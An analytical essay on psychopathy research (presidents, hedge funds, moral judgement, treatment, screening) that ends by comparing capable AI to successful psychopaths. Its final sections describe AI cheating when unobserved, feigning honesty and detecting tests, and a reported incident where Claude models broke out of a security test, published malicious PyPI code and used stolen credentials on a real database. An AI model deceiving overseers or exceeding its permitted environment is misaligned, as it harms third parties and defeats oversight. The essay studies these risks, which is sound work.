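The best-known evidence that boldness helps people succeed comes from a study of US presidents. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) used personality ratings of the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush from 121 biographers and other experts, who described each president as he had been in the five years before taking office. The researchers used published formulas to estimate fearless dominance, self-centred impulsivity and the two factors of the PCL-R from these general ratings.

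They then compared the estimates with historians' ratings of the presidents' performance. In a 2009 survey of 62 historians, presidents higher on fearless dominance got better ratings for overall performance, persuasiveness, handling crises, setting an agenda and relations with Congress. A larger survey gave broadly similar results. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on fearless dominance, followed by John F. Kennedy and Franklin Roosevelt, and William Howard Taft scored lowest. Abraham Lincoln and Rutherford B. Hayes were exceptions to the pattern, as Lincoln scored below average and Hayes came fifth.

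The researchers calculated that fearless dominance accounted for 3.6 per cent of the variation in overall performance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.19. To get this figure, they divided a test statistic by the number of personality ratings, 177. Dividing by the number of presidents would give 15 per cent, so the size of the association is quite uncertain.

The association was also fairly fragile. In the 2009 survey, it fell just short of significance after adjustment for extraversion, although Lilienfeld and colleagues fairly reply that extraversion is partly what they mean by boldness. Fearless dominance did not significantly improve predictions of overall performance from an older formula based on years in office, war years, war heroism, scandal, assassination and intellectual brilliance, but it still helped predict persuasiveness and crisis management.

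A more basic problem is that biographers know how each presidency turned out. Someone who admires Franklin Roosevelt's handling of the war may judge the younger Roosevelt calmer and more commanding than he was. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that the experts didn't know they were rating boldness, but admiration could still affect their ratings of calmness and assertiveness. British surveys gave mostly similar results, which rules out a bias peculiar to American historians, but historians everywhere know the presidents' reputations and could be influenced by them.

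None of the other psychopathic traits was associated with better overall performance. Presidents high on self-centred impulsivity were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour in subordinates. Estimated coldheartedness, the PPI scale closest to callousness, had no significant positive association with any of the main ratings. It had significant negative associations with two of them, pursuing equal justice and the ability to compromise, but the researchers tested so many ratings that one or two such results could occur by chance.

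Factor 1, which combines callousness with charm and deceit, had more mixed results. Presidents who scored high on it were more likely to have won a landslide election, but also more likely to face impeachment resolutions. As a group, the presidents scored 0.74 standard deviations above the general public on Factor 1, compared with 0.42 for fearless dominance. That could mean ruthlessness helps people become president even though it doesn't help them govern. But the questionnaire's comparison scores come from a form meant for relatives, friends and acquaintances, who may give kinder ratings than biographers. The experts also agreed less about Factor 1 than about fearless dominance (correlations between raters were 0.31 and 0.56, respectively), which makes any real effect of Factor 1 on performance harder to detect.

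### Hedge funds

Investment returns are harder to distort than historians' opinions. In *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017), Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner studied 101 hedge fund managers. They coded the managers' behaviour in filmed interviews for signs of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and compared these ratings with ten years of returns from each manager's main fund.

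The funds returned an average of 7.27 per cent a year, and according to HedgeNordic, managers in the top 16 per cent for psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points less. Over ten years, $1 million would make a profit of about $1.02 million at the average rate and about $860,000 at the lower rate. Machiavellianism made no difference to performance, while narcissistic managers took more risk for the same return.

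The hedge fund study's main weakness is its measure of psychopathy. Young (2017), in *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors*, explains that the researchers treated erratic emotional expression as a sign of psychopathy. That might detect impulsiveness or poor control of emotion better than callousness, and it could easily miss a cold, steady manager. The ten years studied also included the global financial crisis, when risky bets may have done unusually badly.

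The managers with low returns may still have been succeeding in their own careers. Hedge funds usually charge fees on the money they hold, so a manager can become rich while clients do worse than they would have elsewhere. The managers studied were also successful as a group. A fund that returned 0.88 percentage points less than their average would still have beaten the 4.36 per cent that the average hedge fund returned over the same period.

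An earlier study by Keltner and ten Brinke found that US senators who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy were less likely to gain co-sponsors for their bills, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports. This need not contradict the finding that bold presidents got on better with Congress, because a measure of psychopathic behaviour as a whole and a measure of boldness can easily give opposite results.

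### Job performance and misconduct

Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined 166 samples, totalling 49,350 people, to find out how psychopathy relates to three kinds of behaviour at work: job performance, voluntary help such as assisting a colleague or taking on extra tasks, and misconduct such as bullying, sabotage or very long breaks.

A recent analysis found that more psychopathic people did their jobs substantially worse, helped less and misbehaved more. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors*, an earlier review of 245 samples, found that dark traits explained a moderate amount of misconduct but not job performance. The newer analysis should carry more weight on psychopathy because it focuses on that trait and includes studies published up to 2024. However, it shows only that the traits and behaviour go together, and some people may become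 more hostile and careless because their jobs are going badly.

Most of the associations were stronger for secondary psychopathy (the impulsive, volatile kind) than for primary psychopathy, which supports the view that poor self-control causes much of the harm at work. Callousness could still be more harmful than the weaker associations for primary psychopathy suggest. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes primary psychopathy as including fearlessness and dominance as well as coldness, so a benefit from boldness could offset the harm from callousness.

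In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly?*, Kranefeld and Blickle studied 477 employees, each paired with a co-worker, and found that the link between boldness and job performance depended on political skill, the ability to read colleagues and influence them. A fearless employee who lacks this skill may just annoy colleagues.

### What subordinates report

Subordinates often see behavior in a leader that superiors miss. The American Psychological Association reports that in Landay and colleagues' analysis, psychopathic leaders looked especially ineffective when their followers rated them. Harms told Medical News Today that psychopathic leaders neither help nor harm a company's bottom line, but their subordinates "will still hate them". Few of the studies measured financial results, so his claim about the bottom line has less support than his claim about subordinates.

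In *When it's not safe to be me*, Sutton and Stapleton (2023) asked 246 full-time employees in New Zealand to rate their managers' boldness, meanness and disinhibition separately, and six weeks later asked about the employees' own engagement and burnout. Employees with bolder managers were more engaged and less burnt out. Those with meaner or more disinhibited managers were less engaged and more burnt out, seemingly in part because they felt less able to be themselves at work.

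The employees supplied all the information, so some of the results may reflect their mood. An exhausted employee may judge a manager harshly, and the six-week gap doesn't prevent that if the exhaustion lasts. Contented employees would probably agree with one of the boldness statements, that the manager is well equipped to deal with stress, whether or not the manager is bold. Still, the results for meanness fit Babiak's finding that colleagues of psychopathic managers rated them as poor team players.

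### Does callousness itself ever help?

Some psychologists think psychopathic traits can help people succeed at work. Louise Wallace, who helped to build the Successful Psychopathy Scale, told Scientific American that companies want people who can make "cutthroat choices", perhaps without much empathy. The same article cites a study of an Australian advertising agency in which senior executives scored higher than junior staff on behaviour linked to psychopathic traits. That behaviour included being charming, poised and calm as well as remorseless, so the study gives no reason to think that remorselessness helped the executives advance. A manager who cares about the staff can also make hard choices, such as closing a failing factory, and may plan the closure better.

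Callous people may at least try harder to get ahead. In *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, Mahadevan and Jordan (2025) asked 591 people how much status, meaning respect and admiration from others, they wanted and how much they thought they had. People with dark traits generally wanted more status after adjustment for the wish to be liked and accepted, and felt they had more of it after a similar adjustment. This was largely true of the bold and antagonistic traits, including meanness, but not of impulsiveness. However, mean people may be poor judges of what others think of them, so their feeling respected does not show that others respect them.

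The evidence fits the idea that boldness helps people with psychopathic traits succeed, while their callousness harms others. Bold presidents got better ratings and bold managers had more engaged staff, while employees under mean managers were more burnt out. But no single study here measured all three traits, followed people's careers and recorded how they affected the people around them. Without such a study, we can't tell whether a callous person would have done just as well with the same boldness and more concern for others.

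Callousness could benefit someone in ways that lower their performance ratings, so poor ratings don't rule out success either. A manager who takes the credit for a colleague's work may get a larger bonus but a lower score for teamwork. Rank and income are better measures of such private gain, and studies using measures like these have so far found little evidence of it. Psychopathy was unrelated to rank among Babiak's managers, and callousness had no significant correlation with socioeconomic status in Wallace's British sample.

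## Can good conduct conceal a lack of concern for others?

A colleague may be considerate because he cares about the people around him or because he has noticed that it benefits him, and his behaviour can look the same either way. To behave well without caring, a person needs to know what other people consider good behaviour and have enough self-control to keep it up. Some callous people have the self-control, but psychologists have disagreed about whether they have the knowledge.

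### Do psychopathic people know right from wrong?

For years the best-known evidence suggested that they did not. It came from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel designed for children. An experimenter describes one child hitting another and a child wearing pyjamas to school, then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By age four, most children say that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. In Turiel's terms, they distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.

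In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, only the non-psychopathic offenders drew the usual distinction. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't really make moral judgements. Neil Levy argued in 2007 that for psychopaths stealing is no more wrong than double-parking, and that they may therefore not be morally responsible for their crimes. Nerantzi (2025), in *All AIs are Psychopaths*, still cites Blair's work as evidence of a severe deficit in moral understanding.

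But the psychopathic offenders tended to deny that *any* of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, as Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*. Someone who thought that all rules were mere conventions should have said that hitting is fine with the teacher's permission. A prisoner who wants to look reformed, however, has a reason to condemn everything. Blair's result may therefore reflect how these men wanted to appear, and ten men are too few to settle much.

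Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, which left less room for strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders separated moral from conventional wrongs, although intelligence and some individual facets of psychopathy did. Levy replied that a forced choice makes the task easier, and that offenders who scored higher on the affective facet did worse. The second point deserves some weight, because the affective facet includes callousness and a total score can easily hide the effect of one facet. Still, the general failure that Blair reported did not reappear in a sample more than five times as large.

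Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) defended the view in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic clinic, and to 35 men from the general public. In some dilemmas, a person can save several lives by harming someone at a distance, for example by flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley. In others, the person must use direct physical force, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted the distant harms more readily, and there were no significant differences between the groups.

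This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. With groups of 14 and 35, a difference has to reach about 0.63 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The researchers also asked "Would you" do it, which tests what a person would choose and only indirectly what he thinks is right. Cima and colleagues didn't measure the "don't care" part in the experiment, but inferred it from the men's crimes and flat emotional responses. Their evidence included a stress test in which the psychopathic offenders' levels of the hormone cortisol did not rise significantly, but a man can stay calm under stress and still care about other people.

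To check whether the psychopathic offenders had lied about the dilemmas, the researchers also asked everyone direct questions, such as how important it is not to steal. The groups again gave similar answers, but this is a poor check for lying because anyone who wants to seem decent will say that stealing is bad. The offenders' answers do suggest that they knew what decent people say, which is all a person needs to know to hide indifference.

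A larger body of research supports the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of only 0.14 between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement, which amounts to 2 per cent of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high. A separate analysis of questionnaires about moral priorities found that psychopathic people gave less weight to whether an act harms someone (−0.26). That looks more like a lack of concern than a lack of knowledge, though they also gave somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority.

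Some researchers have tried to separate knowledge from personal standards more directly. Tassy and colleagues reported their main result in the title of their paper, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment in which American online workers answered either for themselves or for society. If psychopathic people fully understood society's standards and simply rejected them, psychopathy should have affected only the answers people gave for themselves. The results suggested that it affected both, so more psychopathic people may also have a slightly different idea of what society thinks. This difference is probably too small to stop most of them from working out how to behave at work.

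### Early release

Prison staff and parole boards must judge whether a prisoner's good behaviour will last. In 2009 the Canadian psychologists Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson reported that psychopathic prisoners were about two and a half times as likely as others to gain conditional release, despite having longer criminal records, and that they did worse once they were out.

Psychopathic prisoners may well win release by deceiving the board, but a study of release decisions can't show what persuaded the board. Sentence length, the type of offence and how often a prisoner applies also affect who gets out. To establish deception, researchers would need to compare what prisoners told the board with what they said or did elsewhere, and check whether the prisoners who misled the board most were the most likely to be released.

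Whatever the reason, the parole boards seem to have made poor use of psychopathy scores. Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, combined meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and measures of violence, aggression and reoffending. Some psychopathy tests count past offences, but that isn't a problem for a parole board, which needs only a prediction.

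### Does therapy teach psychopaths to deceive?

The most famous study of treatment for psychopaths appeared to show that therapy makes them more dangerous. From the 1960s, a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, ran a "therapeutic community" in which patients were supposed to develop empathy and responsibility for one another. In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years there with similar offenders who had mostly gone to prison instead, and followed them for an average of more than ten years. The table shows how many offended again, as reported by Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002) in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*.

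| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic men: any new offence | 90% | 87% |
| Psychopathic men: violent offence | 55% | 77% |
| Other men: any new offence | 58% | 44% |
| Other men: violent offence | 39% | 22% |

The programme seems to have helped the non-psychopathic men but made the psychopathic ones more violent. Robert Hare and others took this as a sign that therapy gives psychopaths new excuses and a better understanding of other people's weaknesses.

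Penetanguishene is a poor basis for conclusions about ordinary therapy. Patients could not leave the programme and largely ran it themselves, with little professional supervision. They spent up to two weeks naked in a sealed "total encounter capsule", where they were fed through tubes in the walls. Staff gave the psychopathic patients LSD and alcohol to break down their glibness and make them anxious. After such treatment, almost any effect on later violence would be unsurprising, and deception is only one of many possible explanations.

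During the programme, the psychopathic men were more likely than other patients to end up in seclusion for disruptive or violent behaviour, and such incidents predicted reoffending. So an observer who judged these men by their conduct would often have been right to worry about them. Staff at another therapeutic community, in Saskatoon, do not seem to have been charmed either. They rated psychopathic patients' motivation at 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.8 for patients with low psychopathy scores.

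A study of 278 men in seven English prisons came closer to supporting the idea that therapy teaches manipulation. Overall psychopathy made no difference to the effect of short courses in anger management and social skills. But among men with high scores on Factor 1, which covers charm and deceit as well as callousness, 86 per cent of those who took the courses were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59 per cent of those who did not. The same pattern appeared for educational and vocational courses, though, which are unlikely to teach anyone how to exploit people. The men were not randomly assigned to courses, so those who signed up may already have differed from those who did not.

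Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree divided 283 imprisoned sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario, into four groups by whether they scored high or low on psychopathy and whether they behaved well or badly in treatment. Those who scored high on psychopathy and behaved well were more than five times as likely to commit a serious new offence as the other three groups combined. If this were true in general, good conduct by a psychopathic patient would be a warning sign. But when Barbaree returned to these men in 2005 with a longer follow-up and better data on their offences, good behaviour in treatment was no longer linked to a higher risk among the psychopathic men, though psychopathy itself still predicted reoffending.

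Another Canadian study found nearly the opposite pattern. Researchers followed 220 adolescent sex offenders for an average of ten years. Among those with high psychopathy scores, 30 per cent of those who completed treatment went on to commit a violent offence, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. Completing treatment, a form of good conduct, was therefore a favourable sign even in psychopathic teenagers. This doesn't show that the treatment worked, because the teenagers who dropped out may have been more impulsive to begin with.

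Skeem and colleagues then studied ordinary outpatient care among 871 psychiatric patients who were not prisoners. They classed 72 as psychopathic and another 195 as possibly psychopathic. Psychopathic patients who received enough treatment seemed to become less violent to about the same extent as other patients. The researchers adjusted for differences in who received treatment, which is reasonable but weaker than random assignment.

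Reviews have also been more hopeful than the Penetanguishene result. A meta-analysis of 44 studies by the psychologist Randall Salekin found an average success rate of 62 per cent for treatments of psychopathy, though only 25 per cent for therapeutic communities, little better than the 20 per cent in control groups. These figures need some caution because many of the studies defined psychopathy loosely, and some measured success by clinical improvement, which a deceptive patient would fake. *The 'antisocial' person*, a later review, found no evidence that treatment itself promotes crime. *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder* likewise describes the evidence that therapy is useless or harmful for psychopathic patients as limited.

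The treatment studies give little support to the idea that therapy makes psychopaths better liars. But few of them measured deception, and they don't rule out deception by individual patients.

### Faking, informants and records

People can lie on psychopathy questionnaires. In 2001 the psychologist John Edens and colleagues asked undergraduates to complete the PPI while trying to make a good impression, and their psychopathy scores fell. But a 2013 meta-analysis led by James Ray found that, in practice, people with higher psychopathy scores did not generally flatter themselves more than others on such questionnaires. If anything, they described themselves less favourably.

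This is reassuring about people who admit to callousness in an anonymous survey, but it tells us little about people who hide it. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 are very callous, and 30 of them successfully pretend to be kind. Their scores will be low, so the researchers will count them as kind. The 70 who score high are those who told the truth, so a study of that group will make callous people seem more honest than they are.

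Gillespie and colleagues found that psychopathy was more closely related to dangerousness when people described themselves than when clinicians rated them. This may not mean that questionnaires measure psychopathy better, because some of the studies also relied on people's own reports of their aggression. A person who conceals callousness will probably conceal fights too, while a frank person admits to both, and this alone would make the two sets of answers correlate.

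One remedy is to ask other people about the person. A callous person has most reason to be pleasant to those who can reward or punish him, so people with less power should be better informants. Consistent with this, followers gave psychopathic leaders especially poor ratings. A manager's references, however, usually come from former bosses, the people he had most reason to impress. Informants can also be loyal, resentful or fooled, and asking more of them adds little if they all saw only the same polished public behaviour.

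A PCL-R rater can check what a prisoner says against his file. If a charming man claims to have been a devoted father, the file may show that he abandoned his children. The file is much less useful if he has been careful, because it contains only what others noticed and wrote down.

### What a screen for self-control lets through

Employers and universities rarely measure callousness, but their usual checks of references, exam results and criminal records tend to exclude people with poor self-control. The number of callous people they also exclude depends on how strongly callousness correlates with disinhibition.

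Suppose 1,000 people apply to an organisation, and 100 of them belong to the most callous tenth of the population. The organisation admits the 500 applicants who are below average in disinhibition. If callousness and disinhibition are unrelated, 50 of the callous applicants get in and make up 10 per cent of those admitted, the same share as among the applicants. If the traits correlate at 0.5, which is close to the usual figure for people in general, only about 16 get in, and they make up about 3 per cent.

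The next table adds a weaker correlation and a stricter screen, passed only by people at least one standard deviation below average in disinhibition. The figures hold if both traits follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between callousness and disinhibition | Very callous people among those admitted by the first screen | Very callous people among those admitted by the stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
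| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1% |

When callousness and poor self-control correlate at 0.5, making a screen for self-control stricter removes most of the remaining callous people. When the traits are unrelated, even an extremely strict screen does not reduce the proportion of callous people among those who pass. Good conduct of this kind is therefore evidence of concern for others only to the extent that the two traits are correlated among the people the organisation is screening. If most applicants have already passed several such screens, the traits may be less closely related among them than in the general population.

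The data on Cypriot pupils allow a rough check in real people. Of the pupils who did not change during the year, 15 per cent were callous. The figure was 10 per cent among those with few conduct problems and 54 per cent among those with lasting ones. Bad behaviour was therefore much more informative about callousness than good behaviour. Most of the pupils behaved well, so learning that a particular pupil did so lowered the odds of callousness only slightly.

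The screening example also leaves out that callousness can cause bad behaviour without impulsiveness. Planned aggression was raised even among the Cypriot pupils who were callous but otherwise well behaved, so an observer who looked for it would learn something about callousness that a test of self-control would miss.

How much good conduct reveals about concern for others depends on what the person stands to gain from it. A disciplined, callous employee has a strong reason to behave during a six-month probation, when he would lose the job for a lapse. If ten of a hundred recruits are like this and all ten behave perfectly, while five of the other ninety slip up and have to leave, callous recruits make up 10 of the 95 who pass, a slightly higher share than before.

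Conduct is more revealing when a person could safely gain by being selfish. Generosity in a dictator game, where the other player can't retaliate, is therefore better evidence of concern than a fair offer in an ultimatum game, provided that the player doesn't expect anyone to find out what he gave. Everyday examples include returning money that the owner would never have missed, or helping a colleague who is about to leave and can't return the favour. Observers seldom see such acts, because a person who knows he is being watched may be trying to impress the observer.

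## Is a capable AI system like a successful psychopath?

Headline writers have called AI systems psychopaths for years, usually because a program can talk fluently about feelings it presumably doesn't have. Nerantzi, a legal scholar, asked which AI systems and which psychopaths the comparison might fit.

The psychopath in Nerantzi's comparison is someone who scores very high on Factor 1 of the PCL-R and only mildly high on Factor 2, rather than a typical prisoner. Such a person lacks empathy and remorse but plans well, leads a fairly normal life and may succeed in business. The AI system is what textbooks call a rational agent, a program that picks the actions most likely to achieve a goal set by its designers.

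### Amoral but rational

Nerantzi argues that capable AI systems and successful psychopaths both lack moral emotions but can still reason well about how to reach their goals. Moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, lead people to treat others decently without calculating whether they will benefit. An AI system can imitate the effects of these emotions. A customer-service chatbot may recognise that a customer is angry and reply soothingly, but in Nerantzi's view it can't share the anger, so it has at most a version of cognitive empathy.

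Good reasoning makes this lack of moral emotion more dangerous, because reasoning alone does not rule out harmful means. A system whose only goal is to win at chess might blackmail its opponent, and one that has to maximise profits might manipulate the market. Nerantzi likens both the system and the psychopath to *homo economicus*, the perfectly selfish, calculating agent of economic theory.

She also limits the comparison. AI systems choose their actions but not their ultimate goals, and there isn't enough evidence that they are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain. A psychopath is a sentient person who could in principle feel guilt but doesn't, whereas a system that can't feel anything can't feel guilt either.

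Nerantzi is mainly interested in blame. Some philosophers think psychopaths are not responsible for their crimes because they can't respond to moral reasons, and most writers on AI excuse machines on similar grounds. Other philosophers hold psychopaths responsible because they can reason about what they are doing. Anyone who takes that view should explain why it doesn't extend to an AI system that reasons equally well. Nerantzi hopes that comparing the two debates will expose such inconsistencies.

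A swindler exploits people for his own benefit, while an AI system with an assigned goal works for whoever assigned it, so it is misleading to describe both as self-interested. A program that felt nothing but gave weight to people's welfare in every choice would still treat them much as a caring person does. So even if AI systems lack emotion, they aren't necessarily callous.

One of Nerantzi's own examples points to another difference. Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, became emotionally numb after a tumour damaged his frontal lobe. He also struggled with trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment, and took irrational risks. So in people, damage to emotion can also impair planning, and callousness tends to come with poor self-control. Machines may lack this link, in which case an AI system's self-control is no evidence that it cares about anyone. Similarly,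 screening applicants for self-control doesn't reduce the share who are callous if the two traits are unrelated.

### The argument that superintelligence would be ruthless

The textbook rational agent poorly describes today's chatbots, which first learn by predicting human writing. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes (2026) thinks this difference is important but temporary. He argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies, unless researchers invent a way to prevent this. Byrnes uses "sociopath" in its everyday sense. In triarchic terms, he predicts extreme callousness with very little disinhibition.

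The argument has six steps:

1. An AI that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences must have some way of finding the right actions, because random ones would almost never work.
2. In practice there are only two ways. The AI can search for actions that lead to particular outcomes, or it can copy what skilled people would do.
3. Searching for outcomes is ruthless by default, because the search will settle on any means that works.
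4. Copying is not ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless.
5. Copying can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence has to go far beyond it.
6. Superintelligence will therefore search for outcomes, and it will be ruthless by default.

Byrnes bases the third step on experience with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to earn a high score. Such programs are notorious for scoring well in ways their designers didn't want. If the goal is to make a person happy, the best-scoring plan may be to drug him. A penalty for lying becomes a penalty for getting caught, since trainers can punish only the lies they notice.

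For the fifth step, Byrnes points out that people 30,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and their descendants invented science and industry without being given textbooks. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, the models would need to keep learning from their own ideas and to have some test of which ones work. Training on that test would gradually outweigh what they had learned from people. If each year added a tenth as much training material as the human writing they began with, that writing would make up half the total after ten years and about 1 per cent after a thousand.

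In February 2026 Byrnes thought that language models could not reach superintelligence and that some other kind of AI would get there first. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that forecast, because if someone does find a way to get language models there, he expects the method to rely on searching for outcomes, with the same result.

The second step is the weakest. When a commenter asked why there should be only two ways, Byrnes replied that lots of people would be working on any other plausible route to superintelligence and he would have heard of it. That is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't rule out a method nobody has thought of. Real systems also combine copying with searching, and it is hard to predict how ruthless a mixture will be.

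### Why most people aren't ruthless

People are an obvious problem for the third step, because they pursue outcomes well enough to build civilisations and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave people social instincts, and that AI programmers would have to supply something similar. He thinks a workable method probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

His later proposal, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes two human instincts that programmers might adapt. With "Sympathy Reward", a person finds it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person, so people want others to like them. Over time it also leads people to take pride in being honest or helpful. Programmers would write versions of both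 into the part of the AI that determines what counts as success, and would leave out spite towards enemies.

Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval is supposed to restrain the AI by making it respect social norms and people's own preferences.

Byrnes worries about how this could go wrong:

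- The AI might sympathise with the wrong things. It could ignore people as people ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Its desire for certain outcomes might slowly erode its respect for norms, for instance by changing the norms themselves.
- Approval might work only while there is some chance of getting caught.

The worry about getting caught is closest to the problem of the successful psychopath. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would detect, so fear of exposure would no longer restrain it. An AI that was callous but cautious would behave well until it had a safe enough plan.

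Byrnes doubts that his own honesty comes mainly from fear. He worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, yet he is hardly bothered by openly annoying someone when he is confident he is right. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive without any prospect of punishment, but only if it develops in the right way. Rewarding an AI with people's approval could easily teach it only to seem honest, which is easier to learn than being honest because people react immediately to how someone comes across.

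He would therefore rather start with an AI that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things, hoping it will come to take pride in telling people the truth. This is his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail.

Research on psychopathy gives the general idea some support. Callous people can reason and plan about as well as anyone else, so concern for others must depend on something besides intelligence. But this doesn't show that what they lack is a pair of inborn rewards, or that programmers could reproduce it in a machine with no body or childhood.

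### Could human-like values survive?

Several commenters on Byrnes's essay thought that language models might keep human-like values as they become more capable. A model that begins by imitating people could learn to pursue ambitious goals with scruples, as a conscientious scientist does. One commenter thought this was more likely than not if developers keep training the model's character while it learns new things. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. If AI systems do the same, early training could influence them far more than its 1 per cent share of the training material suggests.

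Byrnes answered that a system that keeps learning needs some external standard of success, or its errors will build up. He thinks this standard will, after enough learning, replace the niceness the system took from human writing. The two sides disagree partly about whether character training can be a lasting part of the standard, and neither can settle that question without a system that learns in this way.

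Another objection is that imitation might achieve more than Byrnes allows. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people could invent it too. If a language model couldn't, that would show that it imitates people badly, not that imitation itself is limited. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning itself. If that is right, the fifth step applies to language models and not to imitation in general. A model that learned how people make discoveries might also acquire the motives that keep most discoverers from being ruthless.

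A third commenter doubted that pretending to care is a good strategy. People are good at reading one another, so someone who exploited his friends whenever he thought he could get away with it would soon have few friends. Developers can watch an AI system far more closely than people can watch one another. They can record everything it does, rerun the same situation with changes and examine its internal workings. Byrnes thinks a capable pretender could cope by acting as an honest system would whenever honesty serves it best, and by trying to work out when people are testing it.

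Suppose an AI in training gains 1 point each time it cheats unnoticed and loses 20 when its trainers catch it. If they catch one attempt in ten, it loses an average of 1.1 points per attempt (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). If it cheats only when the risk of being caught is one in a hundred, it gains an average of about 0.8 points (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20). The training therefore rewards cheating as long as the AI is careful. An honest system scores higher than a careful cheat only if the cheat often misjudges when people are watching, or if the trainers can see its intentions as well as its actions.

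Byrnes also said he would definitely be confused if a company trained an AI by trial and error alone, with no human text, and it turned out not to be psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model still wasn't psychopathic after so much trial-and-error training that its reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have, discusses a related case, an AI built to have no values of its own and to care only about conforming to outside instructions. Such an AI might refuse to help make a biological weapon because its rules forbid it, without caring about the victims. Anthropic accepts that this AI might be less likely to resist human control, but if it ever stopped conforming, it would have no other ethical reason to behave well. The company therefore tries to give Claude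 good values of its own while putting a high priority on human oversight. The constitution states Anthropic's aims and isn't evidence that the training works.

### Break-ins during security tests

Several of Anthropic's Claude models did real harm in 2026 by breaking into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents in unusual detail. The models were taking tests in which they had to hack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

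In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found a disposable email service instead, opened an account and published the code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably security companies' scanners. One scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a real company's database.

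In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic doubts this was an honest mistake. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model from several points with altered evidence. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the setting was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went beyond its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of runs either way. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated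 way to do so in 22 per cent of runs.

Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could lead to harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The table compares this behaviour with psychopathic traits, which is an interpretation and not Anthropic's.

| Trait | What fits | What doesn't fit |
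|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition | The model kept going despite likely harm, and reminders of the rules soon lost their effect | It followed one plan through hundreds of steps |
| Callousness | Signs that it might harm real people hardly changed its actions | It mostly stood down when the evidence was unmistakable |
| Deceit | It admitted possible harm more often when told that its operators wouldn't see the answer | It didn't try to conceal its actions |

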